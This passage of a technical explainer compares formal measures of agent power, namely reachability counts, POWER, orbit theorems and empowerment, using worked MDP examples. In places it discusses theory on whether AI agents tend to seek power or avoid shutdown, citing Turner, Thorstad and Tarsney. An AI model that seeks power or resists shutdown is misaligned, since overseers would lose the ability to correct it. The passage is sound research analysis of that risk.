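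Z(s) equals 1 only if no state's largest share exceeds its share under the policy we took. We could have taken any policy, so each state's share must be the same under every policy. Conversely, if each state's share is the same under every policy, then that share is also its largest, and the largest shares add up to 1. So Z(s) = 1 exactly when the agent's choices make no difference to where it spends its time. This can happen even when the agent has many actions, as in a cell with ten buttons that do nothing.

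The coin toss is another case in which the agent has no influence. The junction has a share of 0.1 and each room has 0.45, so Z is 1. If the agent instead has two actions that choose between the rooms, Z is 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.9. C also rises by 0.9, but from 1.9 rather than 1, because it includes rooms that the agent could reach only by luck.

A choice of order raises Z only slightly. Suppose the agent must pass through two rooms, in either order, on its way to a third where it stays. Each of the first two rooms has a share of 0.09 if the agent visits it first and 0.081 if it visits it second. Z includes the larger share for both, so it equals 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.729 = 1.009. That seems about right, since the choice affects the agent's future so little.

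### The forced corridor

The difference between C and Z is greatest when an agent passes through many states and controls none of it. Take a corridor of ten further states beyond the one where the agent stands. Each state has a single exit to the next, and the last is a dead end. The agent will reach every one of them if the process lasts long enough, so

C = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 6.86.

This is higher than both the hub's 3.7 and the start's 5.23. Z is exactly 1 because there is only one way to go. An agent choosing between the corridor and the hub would enter the corridor to maximize C or go to the hub to maximize Z.

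If every state of the corridor gains an action that lets the agent stand still, C remains 6.86, because waiting does not help the agent reach anything. Z rises from 1 to 6.86, because the agent can now stop in any state it reaches and stay there. C counts reachable states even if the agent could not have avoided them, while Z exceeds 1 only where the agent has a choice.

This makes Z the better candidate for a measure of control. Z is also the total that enters POWER when the rewards are indicator rewards, and its logarithm is related to the information that an agent's choices can carry. But Z gives little weight to states the agent only passes through, which is a drawback when the goal is a single event. A courier whose task is to ring a doorbell and leave can complete it, even though nobody can hold the state of ringing a doorbell. C gives that goal full credit on arrival, while Z gives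 it only a tenth unless the state description also records that the bell has rung. With that record, the agent can hold the state of having rung it.

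## Average optimal value as a formal measure of power

Every goal so far has been a single state. An agent may also want several states to different degrees, which a reward function can express by assigning each state a number. Turner and colleagues define POWER by averaging optimal value over such reward functions. If each reward function rewards only one state, POWER is the visit-share total Z in different units. If many states can be rewarded at once, POWER is no longer equivalent to Z and can rank states differently.

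### The definition and its two corrections

The formal measure of power starts from average optimal value, which is the optimal value V*_R(s) of the current state s, averaged over reward functions R drawn from a probability distribution. Turner and colleagues find two faults with this average as a measure of power. It includes R(s), the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot influence. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, a dead end whose reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1 has an average optimal value of 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, although the agent is equally stuck in both cases.

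Their definition corrects both faults:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions. The subtraction removes the current reward. The factor in front works because the discount weights of the remaining steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), and dividing by that total turns a discounted sum into a weighted average. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an optimal agent gets from the next step onwards. For the dead end it is 0.5 at every discount factor.

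Turner and colleagues compare the dead end with a state that has one neighbour and in which the agent can stay. All rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the agent can also stay in the neighbour, POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of the two rewards. If it must return immediately from the neighbour, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or 0.588 at γ = 0.9.

POWER cannot exceed the expected value of the largest reward in the environment. It equals this value if the agent can move to any state in one step with certainty and stay there.

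### POWER for single-state goals

Suppose the rewards are indicator rewards and each of the n states is equally likely to be the goal. The optimal value for goal g is then U(s,g), which pays for every step spent in g. Multiplied by 1 − γ, it is the largest visit share, so the values of U over all goals add up to Z(s)/(1 − γ), and the average optimal value is Z(s)/(n(1 − γ)). The current state is the goal with probability 1/n, so the reward to subtract is 1/n on average. Putting these into the definition gives

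n·POWER(s) = (Z(s) − (1 − γ))/γ,

or, the other way round, Z(s) = (1 − γ) + γ·n·POWER(s). Since n and γ are the same for every state of an environment, POWER with single-state goals ranks states exactly as Z does.

At γ = 0.9, the formula gives (1 − 0.1)/0.9 = 1 for the fork's cell, (2.8 − 0.1)/0.9 = 3 for its hub and (3.52 − 0.1)/0.9 = 3.8 for its start.

We can check these numbers by adding up the largest visit share for each state, counting from the next step onwards. From the hub, the agent can enter any of the three rooms at the next step and stay there, so each room contributes 1 and the total is 3. From the start, it can enter the cell at the next step and stay there, which contributes 1. It can spend only one step at the hub, which contributes 0.1. It can enter any of the three rooms one step later and stay there, so each room contributes 0.9, or 2.7 together. The total from the start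 is 3.8.

If the agent can hold every state it can reach, including the one it is in, then Z equals C and the formula becomes

n·POWER(s) = 1 + (C(s) − 1)/γ.

The current state still contributes 1, because the agent can stay there, and dividing the rest by γ has the same effect as moving every other state one step closer. This version does not apply to the start of the fork, where it would give 5.7 instead of 3.8 because C gives full credit for passing through the start and the hub.

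### Independent rewards

With single-state goals, exactly one state gives a reward. Turner and colleagues more often illustrate POWER with rewards that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so several states can have high rewards at once. This difference strongly affects how much an extra option adds to the average optimal value.

Consider a hub with k rooms, all one step away and all possible to hold. An optimal agent enters the room with the highest reward and stays there, so POWER is the expected maximum of k uniform rewards. The maximum is below x only if all k rewards are, which has probability x^k. The expected maximum is therefore the integral of 1 − x^k from 0 to 1, which is

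POWER = k/(k + 1).

With single-state goals, an agent that can reach k of n rooms has an average optimal value of k/n. Only one room is rewarded at a time, so each new room covers a goal the others don't, and going from three rooms to four adds 1/n, as does going from 99 to 100. With independent uniform rewards, the fourth room adds 0.05 and the hundredth adds about 0.0001, because an extra room helps only if its reward is higher than all the others, which becomes less likely as the number of rooms grows.

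At the start of the fork, an optimal agent goes left if the cell's reward exceeds 0.1 times the hub's reward plus 0.9 times the best room's reward. The larger of these two quantities averages 0.778 over all draws.

| State | n·POWER, single-state goals | POWER, single-state goals | POWER, independent uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | 3.8 | 0.633 | 0.778 |
| R (hub) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
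| L (sealed cell) | 1 | 0.167 | 0.5 |

The order is the same in both cases, but the ratios differ. The hub has three times the cell's POWER under single-state goals, but only one and a half times under uniform rewards. Adding unreachable states to the fork would lower POWER for single-state goals, because it would lower A, but not for independent rewards.

A third distribution connects these two. Let every state independently pay 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. From a hub with k rooms, the agent gets 1 at every later step unless all k rooms pay nothing, so

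POWER = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For three rooms and p = 0.01, this is 0.0297, very close to pk = 0.03. For p = 0.5 it is 0.875, far below pk = 1.5. When p is small enough, at most one state has a reward in nearly every draw, and each state is equally likely to be that one. As p approaches 0, POWER divided by p therefore approaches the count, which is n·POWER for single-state goals. At the start of the fork, for example, this limit is 3.8.

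Whether rewards count as sparse depends on the number of options. With 100 rooms and p = 0.01, POWER is 0.634 instead of 100 × 0.01 = 1, because several rooms often contain a reward at the same time.

### A sure three against a gamble on six

Each extra room adds less than the one before, which changes how the measures rank risky actions. Turner and colleagues compare actions by the expected POWER of the next state. Suppose one action leads to a hub with three rooms, and the other leads with equal probability to a hub with one room or a hub with six.

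For single-state goals, n·POWER at each hub equals its number of rooms, so the gamble scores higher, with (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5 against 3 for the sure hub. With independent uniform rewards, the sure hub scores higher, with 3/4 = 0.75 against (1/2 + 6/7)/2 ≈ 0.68 for the gamble, because going from one room to three adds 0.25 while going from three to six adds only 0.11.

With rewards of 0 and 1, which option scores higher depends on p, the probability that an outcome has reward 1. At p = 0.1, the gamble scores 0.284 and the sure hub 0.271. At p = 0.3, the gamble scores 0.591 and the sure hub 0.657. The order changes at about p = 0.15. Someone who uses the count therefore implicitly assumes that good outcomes are rare, so that a few extra options are unlikely to include two good ones.

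### Swapping rewards between states

POWER depends on the distribution of rewards, and for some distributions even a dead end has the most POWER. If we know that the agent wants only to be in the fork's cell, the cell has a POWER of 1 and the hub has 0. Turner and colleagues discuss the same problem with their own example, and ask in what sense a state with more options still has more POWER.

They address this by looking at a whole family of distributions. Starting from one distribution, they permute which states get which rewards in every possible way, and call the resulting set of distributions the "orbit". They then count how many distributions in the orbit give one state strictly more POWER and how many give the other strictly more. Proposition 6.6 in their paper gives a condition under which the first number is at least as large as the second, whatever distribution we start from.

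An example with two hubs shows how the proof works. A wide hub leads to rooms a, b and c, and a narrow hub leads to rooms d and e. The agent can stay in any room but not in either hub.

1. For each policy, we write down the expected discounted number of visits to every state. The value of a policy is this list of visits multiplied, state by state, by the rewards. What an agent can do from a hub is then just a set of lists.

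2. We relabel the states in pairs, swapping the narrow hub with the wide one, d with a, and e with b. The narrow hub's two lists turn into two of the wide hub's three lists. In the terms of Turner and colleagues, the wide hub's set "contains a copy" of the narrow hub's set.

3. We take any distribution D and swap the rewards in the same way to get a new distribution D′. Whatever the agent could earn from the narrow hub under D, it can earn from the wide hub under D′, and it also has room c. So the wide hub's POWER under D′ is at least the narrow hub's POWER under D.

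4. Now suppose that the narrow hub has more POWER under D. Swapping twice restores D, so step 3 also applies with D and D′ exchanged. This gives a chain: POWER of the wide hub under D′ ≥ POWER of the narrow hub under D > POWER of the wide hub under D ≥ POWER of the narrow hub under D′. The wide hub therefore has more POWER under D′.

5. Every distribution that puts the narrow hub ahead is now paired with a different one that puts the wide hub ahead. The narrow hub can never be ahead in more than half of the cases where the two differ.

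If we start from the reward given only in room d, the orbit consists of all the single-state rewards. The wide hub has more POWER for three of them, the narrow hub has more for two, and the hubs tie for the rest.

The full condition is slightly weaker than in this example. The copy needs to include only the narrow hub's lists that are strictly best for some reward function. For example, it can leave out a policy that alternates between two states the agent can stay in, since staying in the better one is never worse.

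As worded, the proposition does not cover the fork's hub and cell, because it compares complete lists of visits, including the first step. An agent in the cell always stays where it started, which an agent at the hub cannot do. But POWER ignores the first step. If we remove that step from the lists, we can swap the cell with room a and the same proof works.

Some reward distributions stay the same when the rewards are permuted. Examples are independent rewards that all follow the same distribution, and single-state goals with equal probabilities, since every state is the goal equally often before and after any permutation. The orbit of such a distribution has only one member. Turner and colleagues prove that the comparison then becomes an ordinary inequality, because a result that holds for at least half of a one-member orbit must hold for that member. For equally likely single-state goals,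 n·POWER is therefore at least as large at the wide hub, where it is 3, as at the narrow hub, where it is 2.

The inequality need not be strict. Suppose an agent passes through one of two hallways, x₁ or x₂, on its way to one of two rooms, y₁ or y₂. In one building, x₁ leads only to y₁ and x₂ only to y₂. In another, each hallway leads to both rooms. The agent can reach the same states at the same times in both buildings, so C is 4.42 and n·POWER is 2 in both. But with independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, POWER is 0.651 in the first building and 0.667 in the second, because the agent can always combine the better hallway with the better room only in the second. Turner and colleagues use a similar pair of environments to argue against empowerment, but the example is equally a problem for the count, which considers only one goal state at a time.

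### What permuting the goals can show

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to using this theorem as evidence about how agents will behave, because an agent maximizes its own reward function, not permutations of it. In his example, an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, even though it would do something else under many permutations of its values. The theorem would be stronger evidence if the agent could easily have had the permuted goals, but showing this requires a separate argument about how agents get their goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice. The same doubt applies to weighting all states equally.

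Thorstad also imagines replacing the single state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that entering Dreamland is usually optimal. In the fork, this would mean replacing the sealed cell with, say, ten cells that the agent can stay in or move between freely. The count n·POWER would rise from 1 to 10, well above the hub's 3. One can accept this result, which would make Dreamland an easy way to make agents harmless, or reply that the ten cells are really all the same, but then the number of states no longer settles the question.

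### Averages and majorities

The theorem counts the distributions on each side, while POWER averages how well the agent does. Suppose an agent must go to hub A or hub B and cannot return. From A, it can enter any of three rooms with certainty. From B, it can try for any of four rooms, but each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise puts the agent in a sink, where it stays.

At γ = 0.9, the discounted counts are

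C(A) = 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7,

C(B) = 1 + 4 × 0.45 + 0.45 = 3.25,

where the last 0.45 is for the sink. A has the higher average. But if we ask which hub is better for each goal, B is ahead. The agent has to choose B if its goal is B itself, one of B's four rooms or the sink, which makes six goals. It has to choose A for only four, namely A itself and A's three rooms. If its goal is the state it started in, the choice makes no difference. More goals favour B, but each of B's rooms contributes only half as much as one of A's.

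The same reversal occurs in POWER, which leaves out the hubs. With equal weight on each single-state goal, n·POWER is 3 at A and 2.5 at B, but B has more POWER for five goals and A for three. Proposition 6.6 doesn't settle the comparison, because no relabelling turns a sure arrival into one with probability 0.5. No theorem of this kind could settle it, because B is ahead by five to three in the orbit of all the single-state rewards, while A is ahead for the equal mixture of those rewards, whose orbit has one member.

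Such a disagreement can also arise in a deterministic environment. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can go north or north-east. With independent uniform rewards, as γ approaches 1, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern state has a POWER of 2/3. But going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, while going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3. They explain that POWER depends on the mean optimal value, while the probability of being optimal measures something more like the median.

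In one layout that produces these values, the agent can go to a northern state or directly to a north-eastern one, which leads to two rooms. From the northern state, it can stay or move to the north-eastern one, so it has three places to settle, compared with two from the north-east. Going north first is a detour if one of the rooms is the best place, so it is optimal only if the northern state is the best of the three, which has probability 1/3. The northern state has more POWER and is the better place to be if the agent does not yet know its goal, but an agent that knows its goal will usually not go there.

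An additional option can also raise the average without changing the majority. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) works with decision trees, in which an agent makes a finite series of choices and ends with one outcome. He counts one branch as more powerful than another if, after some relabelling of outcomes, it offers everything the other offers and more. He proves that an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful branch as the less powerful one, but not always *more* likely.

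In his example, one branch gives three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other branch offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Compared with the first branch, both lotteries shift probability from the first outcome to the second. An agent therefore chooses the second branch exactly when it prefers the second outcome to the first, which is half the time if its goals are random. The extra lottery only improves the result for agents that would have chosen this branch anyway. With independent uniform values for the outcomes, it raises the branch's average optimal value from 0.5 to about 0.53.

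In the fork, the two measures agree. With independent uniform rewards, going right is optimal with probability 0.725 at γ = 0.9 and 0.75 as γ approaches 1. With k rooms behind the hub, the limit is k/(k + 1), or about 0.91 for ten rooms, because the cell and each of the k rooms are then equally likely to be the best dead end. Turner's thesis derives lower bounds for a broader class of decision-makers and finds that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

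### Policies the agent does not know

Turner and colleagues point out that POWER can overstate an agent's power because optimal value includes what the agent could achieve with policies it doesn't know. For example, some policy picks the winning numbers in next week's lottery. They suggest a variant that replaces the optimal policy for each reward function with the best policy the agent knows.

They illustrate the variant with a problem that has an enormous number of actions. From the start, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. From the left, half lead to one dead end and half to a second. From the right, one action leads to a third dead end, another leads to a fourth, and the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon find the first, second and fifth dead ends, but will almost never find the third or fourth, because only one action leads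 to each.

As γ approaches 1, with independent uniform rewards, the variant gives the start a value of 1/2 if the agent acts at random, 3/4 if it can choose among the three dead ends it has found, and 5/6 if it knows all five. The variant can also change which side ranks higher. The right has more POWER because it has three dead ends and the left has two, but an agent that knows only one on the right and both on the left does better on the left. The goal-reaching value H has the same weakness as POWER, since it also assumes the best policy for each goal.

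### POWER on gridworlds

Small problems can be solved exactly, and Turner and colleagues point to public code that computes POWER and the probability of being optimal for small deterministic problems. Researchers at Gladstone AI used software called POWERplay to compute POWER for larger gridworlds, in which an agent moves one cell at a time or stays where it is. They drew an independent reward between 0 and 1 for every cell, then found the optimal values by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the values of all cells until they settle. They averaged these optimal values over many draws.

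On a three-by-three grid, POWER is higher in the centre than in the corners. Every cell is at most two steps from the centre, whereas opposite corners are four steps apart. Because the agent can stay in any cell, we can calculate the values for single-state goals from the discounted count. At γ = 0.9, n·POWER is 8.6 in the centre, 8.32 at the middle of an edge and 8.05 in a corner, out of a maximum of 9.

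The researchers also computed POWER in a maze with discount factors γ from 0.01 to 0.99. At 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was nearly the same for all cells of one type. This matches the formula for independent rewards. When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters, so POWER is close to k/(k + 1), where k is the number of cells the agent can be in at the next step. Counting the current cell, k is 2 at a dead end, 3 in a corridor and 4 at a junction of three passages, which gives values of about 0.67, 0.75 and 0.8.

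At γ = 0.99, the highest values were concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze. Two junctions whose values had been almost equal now had clearly different ones. The agent needs at least ten steps to reach the far corner from one junction, but can reach every cell from the other in at most seven. The same shift from local junctions to central cells appeared on an irregular grid of 220 cells when the researchers raised γ from 0.1 to 0.99.

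The colours in these maps can exaggerate differences, because each map's scale runs from its lowest value to its highest. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards are between 0 and 1. Neighbouring cells therefore differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99, and cells ten steps apart by at most 0.1. In a world where the agent can undo every move, a far-sighted agent has almost the same POWER everywhere. Large differences at high discount factors require moves it cannot undo, like the step into the fork's cell.

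## Empowerment as the logarithm of a related count

Unlike POWER, which requires a distribution of reward functions, empowerment uses no rewards. It treats the environment as a communication channel in which the agent chooses actions and an observer sees only the resulting state. Empowerment is the largest number of bits the agent could send through this channel. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of a count of reachable states. In general, if the horizon is drawn from a suitable distribution, empowerment is at most log₂ Z, where Z is the visit-share total.

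Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate it with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have not thought through when they might need it.

### Information from actions to states

The entropy of a random quantity X measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about it:

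entropy of X = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has an entropy of 3 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another. For an action A and the resulting state S,

I(A;S) = (entropy of S) − (average entropy of S once we know A).

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it is also how much the observer learns about the action from the state. Empowerment is the largest mutual information we can get by varying the probabilities of the actions. This maximum is called the capacity of the channel from A to S.

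At the junction where a coin toss decides between rooms x and y, the agent has only one action. Knowing the action leaves the observer with the same 1 bit of uncertainty about the room, so empowerment is 0. If the agent has one action for each room, knowing the action removes all uncertainty. The actions of an agent that chose x nine times out of ten would convey only 0.47 bits, but equal probabilities would give the maximum of 1 bit, which is the agent's empowerment. The agent need not choose its actions with these probabilities, because empowerment, as Salge and colleagues stress, concerns only how the agent could affect the world.

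Over a horizon of h steps, the input is the whole sequence of h actions and the output is the state after the last one.

### The count at exactly h steps

In a deterministic world, the sequence of actions fixes the final state. The entropy of S once we know A is therefore zero, and I(A;S) is simply the entropy of S. Entropy is largest when all possible outcomes are equally likely. The agent can achieve this by picking one sequence for each state it can reach and choosing among these sequences with equal probability. Empowerment is then

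log₂ (number of states the agent can be in after exactly h steps).

| State | Empowerment, h = 1 | Empowerment, h = 2 or more | C(s) at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | log₂ 2 = 1 | log₂ 4 = 2 | 5.23 |
| R (hub) | log₂ 3 = 1.58 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 | 3.7 |
| L (sealed cell) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ranking here depends on h, as the ranking by C depends on γ. The hub ranks above the start for one step and below it for two or more.

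Because empowerment counts only the states reachable in exactly h steps, it can alternate as h grows. If an agent must step to one of two neighbouring states and then come straight back, its empowerment is 1 bit for every odd h and 0 for every even h. C is 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, because it counts each state once, at its shortest distance. Turner and colleagues use a similar environment to show that empowerment may have no limit as the horizon grows. They also object that the choice of h is arbitrary, even if the agent already has a discount factor.

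If the agent can hold every state, it can arrive early and wait, so "exactly h steps" and "within h steps" give the same count. The number of states within k steps is then 2 to the power of the k-step empowerment. The random-time formula for C becomes

C(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_k γ^k 2^(k-step empowerment).

In such a world, C is the average of 2^empowerment over a random horizon. At the centre of the three-by-three grid, empowerment is 0, 2.32 and 3.17 bits for zero, one and two steps, which correspond to 1, 5 and 9 cells, so C = 0.1 × 1 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.81 × 9 = 7.84.

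The logarithm makes empowerment additive for independent devices. If an agent can set one dial to any of three positions and another to any of four, it has 12 combinations, and log₂ 12 = log₂ 3 + log₂ 4. The logarithm also makes each extra option add less than the one before. In the earlier choice between a hub with three rooms and an even gamble on one room or six, empowerment is 1.58 bits for the hub and averages 1.29 bits for the gamble. POWER for independent uniform rewards is also higher for the hub, although the average number of rooms is higher for the gamble.

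Empowerment does not always agree with POWER. In both of the buildings with two hallways and two rooms, empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon, and C is also the same for both. Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring the information that reaches the whole trajectory, not just the final state, might fix this. The first building allows two trajectories and the second allows four, so this version gives 1 bit for the first and 2 bits for the second. They still consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes because its definition uses optimal value.

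### Noise and feedback

When outcomes are random, equal action probabilities may no longer be best. The standard way to find the best ones is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly compares each action's outcomes with the average outcomes over all actions. Each time, it shifts probability toward the actions with more distinctive outcomes, until the probabilities settle.

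*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the "effective" number of successor states. In one example, a taxi drives around a five-by-five grid, and each move has a 20% chance of being random. Its three-step empowerment ranges from 1.55 to 2.75 nats (natural-log units), or about 5 to 16 effective states. Empowerment is higher in the centre than in the corners. It also rises near a waiting passenger, because picking up the passenger gives the taxi another way to change its situation.

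The original definition assumes that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance, which can underestimate what the agent can do. Suppose the agent is first placed at random in one of two rooms. In the first, the left button leads to x and the right button to y, and in the second the buttons are swapped. An agent that chooses its button in advance reaches x half the time, whichever button it chooses, so its empowerment is 0. An agent that looks at the room first can always reach the state it wants, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues expected such feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation. C, Z and POWER all allow feedback because they are based on policies.

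### An upper bound from the visit-share total

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of empowerment much closer to Z. The paper makes two changes. The agent chooses a policy (a "skill" in the paper) instead of a fixed sequence of actions. The observer sees the state when the process ends, under the survival reading of discounting, so a policy's visit shares are the probabilities of the possible final states. We write Emp(s) for this version, which is the capacity of the channel from policies to the final state.

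With probability 0.1, the observer finds the agent still at the hub and learns nothing about which policy it chose. With probability 0.9, the observer finds the agent in a room and can identify the policy. With three equally likely policies, this gives Emp(R) = 0.9 × log₂ 3 = 1.43 bits.

The upper bound uses a second way to write capacity. Suppose the observer predicts the final state with a probability distribution q, before knowing the policy. If a policy has visit shares p, its divergence from the prediction is

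D(p‖q) = Σ_g p(g) log₂ (p(g)/q(g)).

The more the policy's outcomes differ from the prediction, the larger this number is. Ji and colleagues prove that Emp(s) is the smallest worst-case divergence the observer can guarantee:

Emp(s) = min over q of max over policies of D(p‖q).

Any particular q therefore gives an upper bound. Let m(g) be the largest visit share that any policy from s can give state g, so that the sum of all m(g) is Z(s). We take q(g) = m(g)/Z(s). No policy's share p(g) exceeds m(g), so p(g)/q(g) is at most Z(s) for every state, and the divergence is at most log₂ Z(s). Therefore

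Emp(s) ≤ log₂ Z(s).

At the hub, the bound is log₂ 2.8 = 1.49 bits, close to the true value of 0.9 × log₂ 3 = 1.43 bits. At the start, Z is 3.52 and the bound is 1.82 bits. The right branch provides 1.43 bits once the agent is at the hub. Combining this in the best proportion with the option of going left gives log₂(1 + 2^1.43) = 1.88 bits, and the first step reduces this to a true value of 0.9 × 1.88 = 1.69 bits.

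Since Z is never greater than C, Emp(s) is also at most log₂ C(s). But a large C does not guarantee any empowerment. In the forced corridor, C is 6.86 and Emp is 0. Emp = 0, like Z = 1, means all policies have the same visit shares.

The bound is useful in practice because Z is easier to compute than the capacity. Computing Z requires one optimal policy per goal state, whereas the number of policies that might matter for the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of states. Ji and colleagues therefore sampled policies in their small gridworlds. For each starting state, they drew hundreds of random reward vectors, found the best policy for each vector and ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on the results. In a grid divided by a wall with an opening, empowerment at γ = 0.95 was highest around the opening. In another grid, where a key gave access to extra cells, an agent rewarded for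 empowerment fetched the key and then went to the middle.

### A guessing game

Log₂ Z measures how much seeing the final state helps an observer guess the agent's policy. Suppose we list one best policy for reaching each state, and the agent picks one of the k listed policies with equal probability. An observer who sees nothing guesses the policy correctly with probability 1/k. An observer who sees the final state g names the policy that was most likely to lead there, and is correct with probability equal to the sum of m(g)/k over all states, which is Z/k. Seeing the final state therefore multiplies the observer's chance of success by Z. No other probabilities for the policies can give a larger factor.

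At the hub, this list needs only three policies, because all policies have the same share of the hub itself. The chance of a correct guess rises by a factor of 2.8, from 1/3 to about 0.93. Researchers who study information leaks call the logarithm of this factor "min-capacity" or "maximal leakage". It measures the success of a single guess, while empowerment measures the average reduction in uncertainty.

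### A lower bound from reaching goals

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* provides a bound in the other direction. A person privately holds one of N equally likely goals and acts on it, and an observer tries to work out the goal from the trajectory. If the person usually succeeds, the observer can simply guess the goal that the trajectory fulfilled. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone can still be if they usually guess correctly. If c is the average probability of success, and at least 1/N, the trajectory must carry at least

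log₂ N − h(1 − c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1)

bits about the goal, where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. The information about the goal reaches the trajectory only through the person's actions, so empowerment must be at least as large. The paper measures empowerment here by the information that actions carry to the whole trajectory, with feedback.

In the paper's two-goal example, an attempt at either goal succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in the same failure. The lower bound is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits. The actual information is 0.9 bits, because the trajectory identifies the goal unless the attempt fails. If the person has only these two policies, we can also compute the upper bound, which is log₂(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) = log₂ 1.9 = 0.926 bits because it has to include the failure as a third outcome.

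The lower bound requires disjoint goals, meaning that no trajectory fulfils two of them. It also excludes goals that the person has fulfilled at the outset. The forced corridor shows why the goals must be disjoint. If its ten further states are the goals, the agent has a probability of 0.586 of reaching a randomly chosen one before the process ends. The formula would then give 1.03 bits, although the agent has no choice and the trajectory carries no information about its goal.

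We can avoid the problem by using visit shares. The process ends in exactly one state, so the goals "be in g when the process ends" are always disjoint. With all n states as goals, the average probability of success is c = Z(s)/n. Putting this into the formula gives a lower bound on Emp(s) that depends only on Z and n:

| State | Lower bound from Z | Emp(s) | log₂ Z(s) | log₂ C(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
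| s0 (start) | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 2.39 |
| R (hub) | 0.35 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.89 |
| L (sealed cell) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lower bound is weak partly because some goals are unreachable. At the hub, if we use only the three rooms as goals, c is 0.9 and the bound rises to 1.02 bits.

A second bound in *Goal Revelation* also works for overlapping goals. It compares how often people fulfil the goal they pursue with how often they would fulfil a randomly chosen goal by accident. In the corridor, these rates are equal, so the bound is correctly zero. For the hub's three rooms, the rates are 0.9 and 0.3, and the bound is 1.15 bits. The paper proposes using this bound to monitor how much power an AI system's users keep, because both rates can come from interaction logs.

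### Fifty thousand random states

The same paper reports a simulation to test how closely the measures agree in ordinary cases. It uses 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person has eight actions, each with random probabilities of leading to five possible outcomes, and each outcome is a candidate goal. The person gets one step and takes the action most likely to achieve the goal.

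Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits over the 50,000 states. The outcome contained 0.497 bits of information about the person's goal on average, and the lower bound averaged 0.274 bits.

With one step and no discounting, the paper's measure of individual power is the logarithm of the sum of the highest achievable probabilities of reaching each of the five outcomes. This equals the upper bound on empowerment, and it averaged 1.228 bits, about twice the actual empowerment. The lower bound also increases with this sum. If the outcomes were dead ends, averaged goal-reaching value would therefore rank states in the same order as the lower bound.

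This order and the order by empowerment had an average Kendall correlation of 0.581. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two measures rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways, so these two orders agreed on about 79% of pairs. Empowerment and the information about the goal had a higher correlation, 0.751, but the same state ranked highest on both in only 57.8% of environments. Still, the state with the most information about the goal had, on average, more empowerment than about 98% of the states in its environment.

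Agreement between empowerment and the information about the goal rose to 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions, and fell to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The design also favours agreement, because every outcome is a possible goal and no action has effects that nobody could want.

### Two certain targets or three uncertain ones

Two simple problems show how the rankings can differ. In the first, the agent can reach either of two targets with certainty. In the second, it can aim at any of three targets, hitting the chosen one with probability 0.75 and landing on each of the others with probability 0.125. All targets are dead ends, and we look only at the state after one step.

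| | Two certain targets | Three uncertain targets |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of best probabilities | 2 | 2.25 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.52 bits |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.656 |

The sum is higher for the three uncertain targets, and so is C, at 3.03 against 2.8 when γ = 0.9. Empowerment is much higher for the two certain ones. With three targets, the observer often mistakes one aim for another, which loses more information than the third target adds. The rankings differ in this way whenever the probability of a hit is between 2/3 and about 0.90.

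Channel capacity is the highest rate at which one can send messages almost without error over many uses of the channel. An agent with one goal and only one attempt cares just about the probability that the attempt succeeds, so the sum is the more relevant measure for it. But if some misses are better than others, as with independent rewards, the sum leaves out part of the result, and POWER is slightly higher for the certain targets.

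### The toggle board

Empowerment can also be high because of choices that serve no one's goals. *Goal Revelation* illustrates this with a three-step example in which a robot controls what a person's buttons do. The person wants to enter one of four rooms. The robot can either let the room buttons work or let the person flip seven switches on a board unrelated to the rooms.

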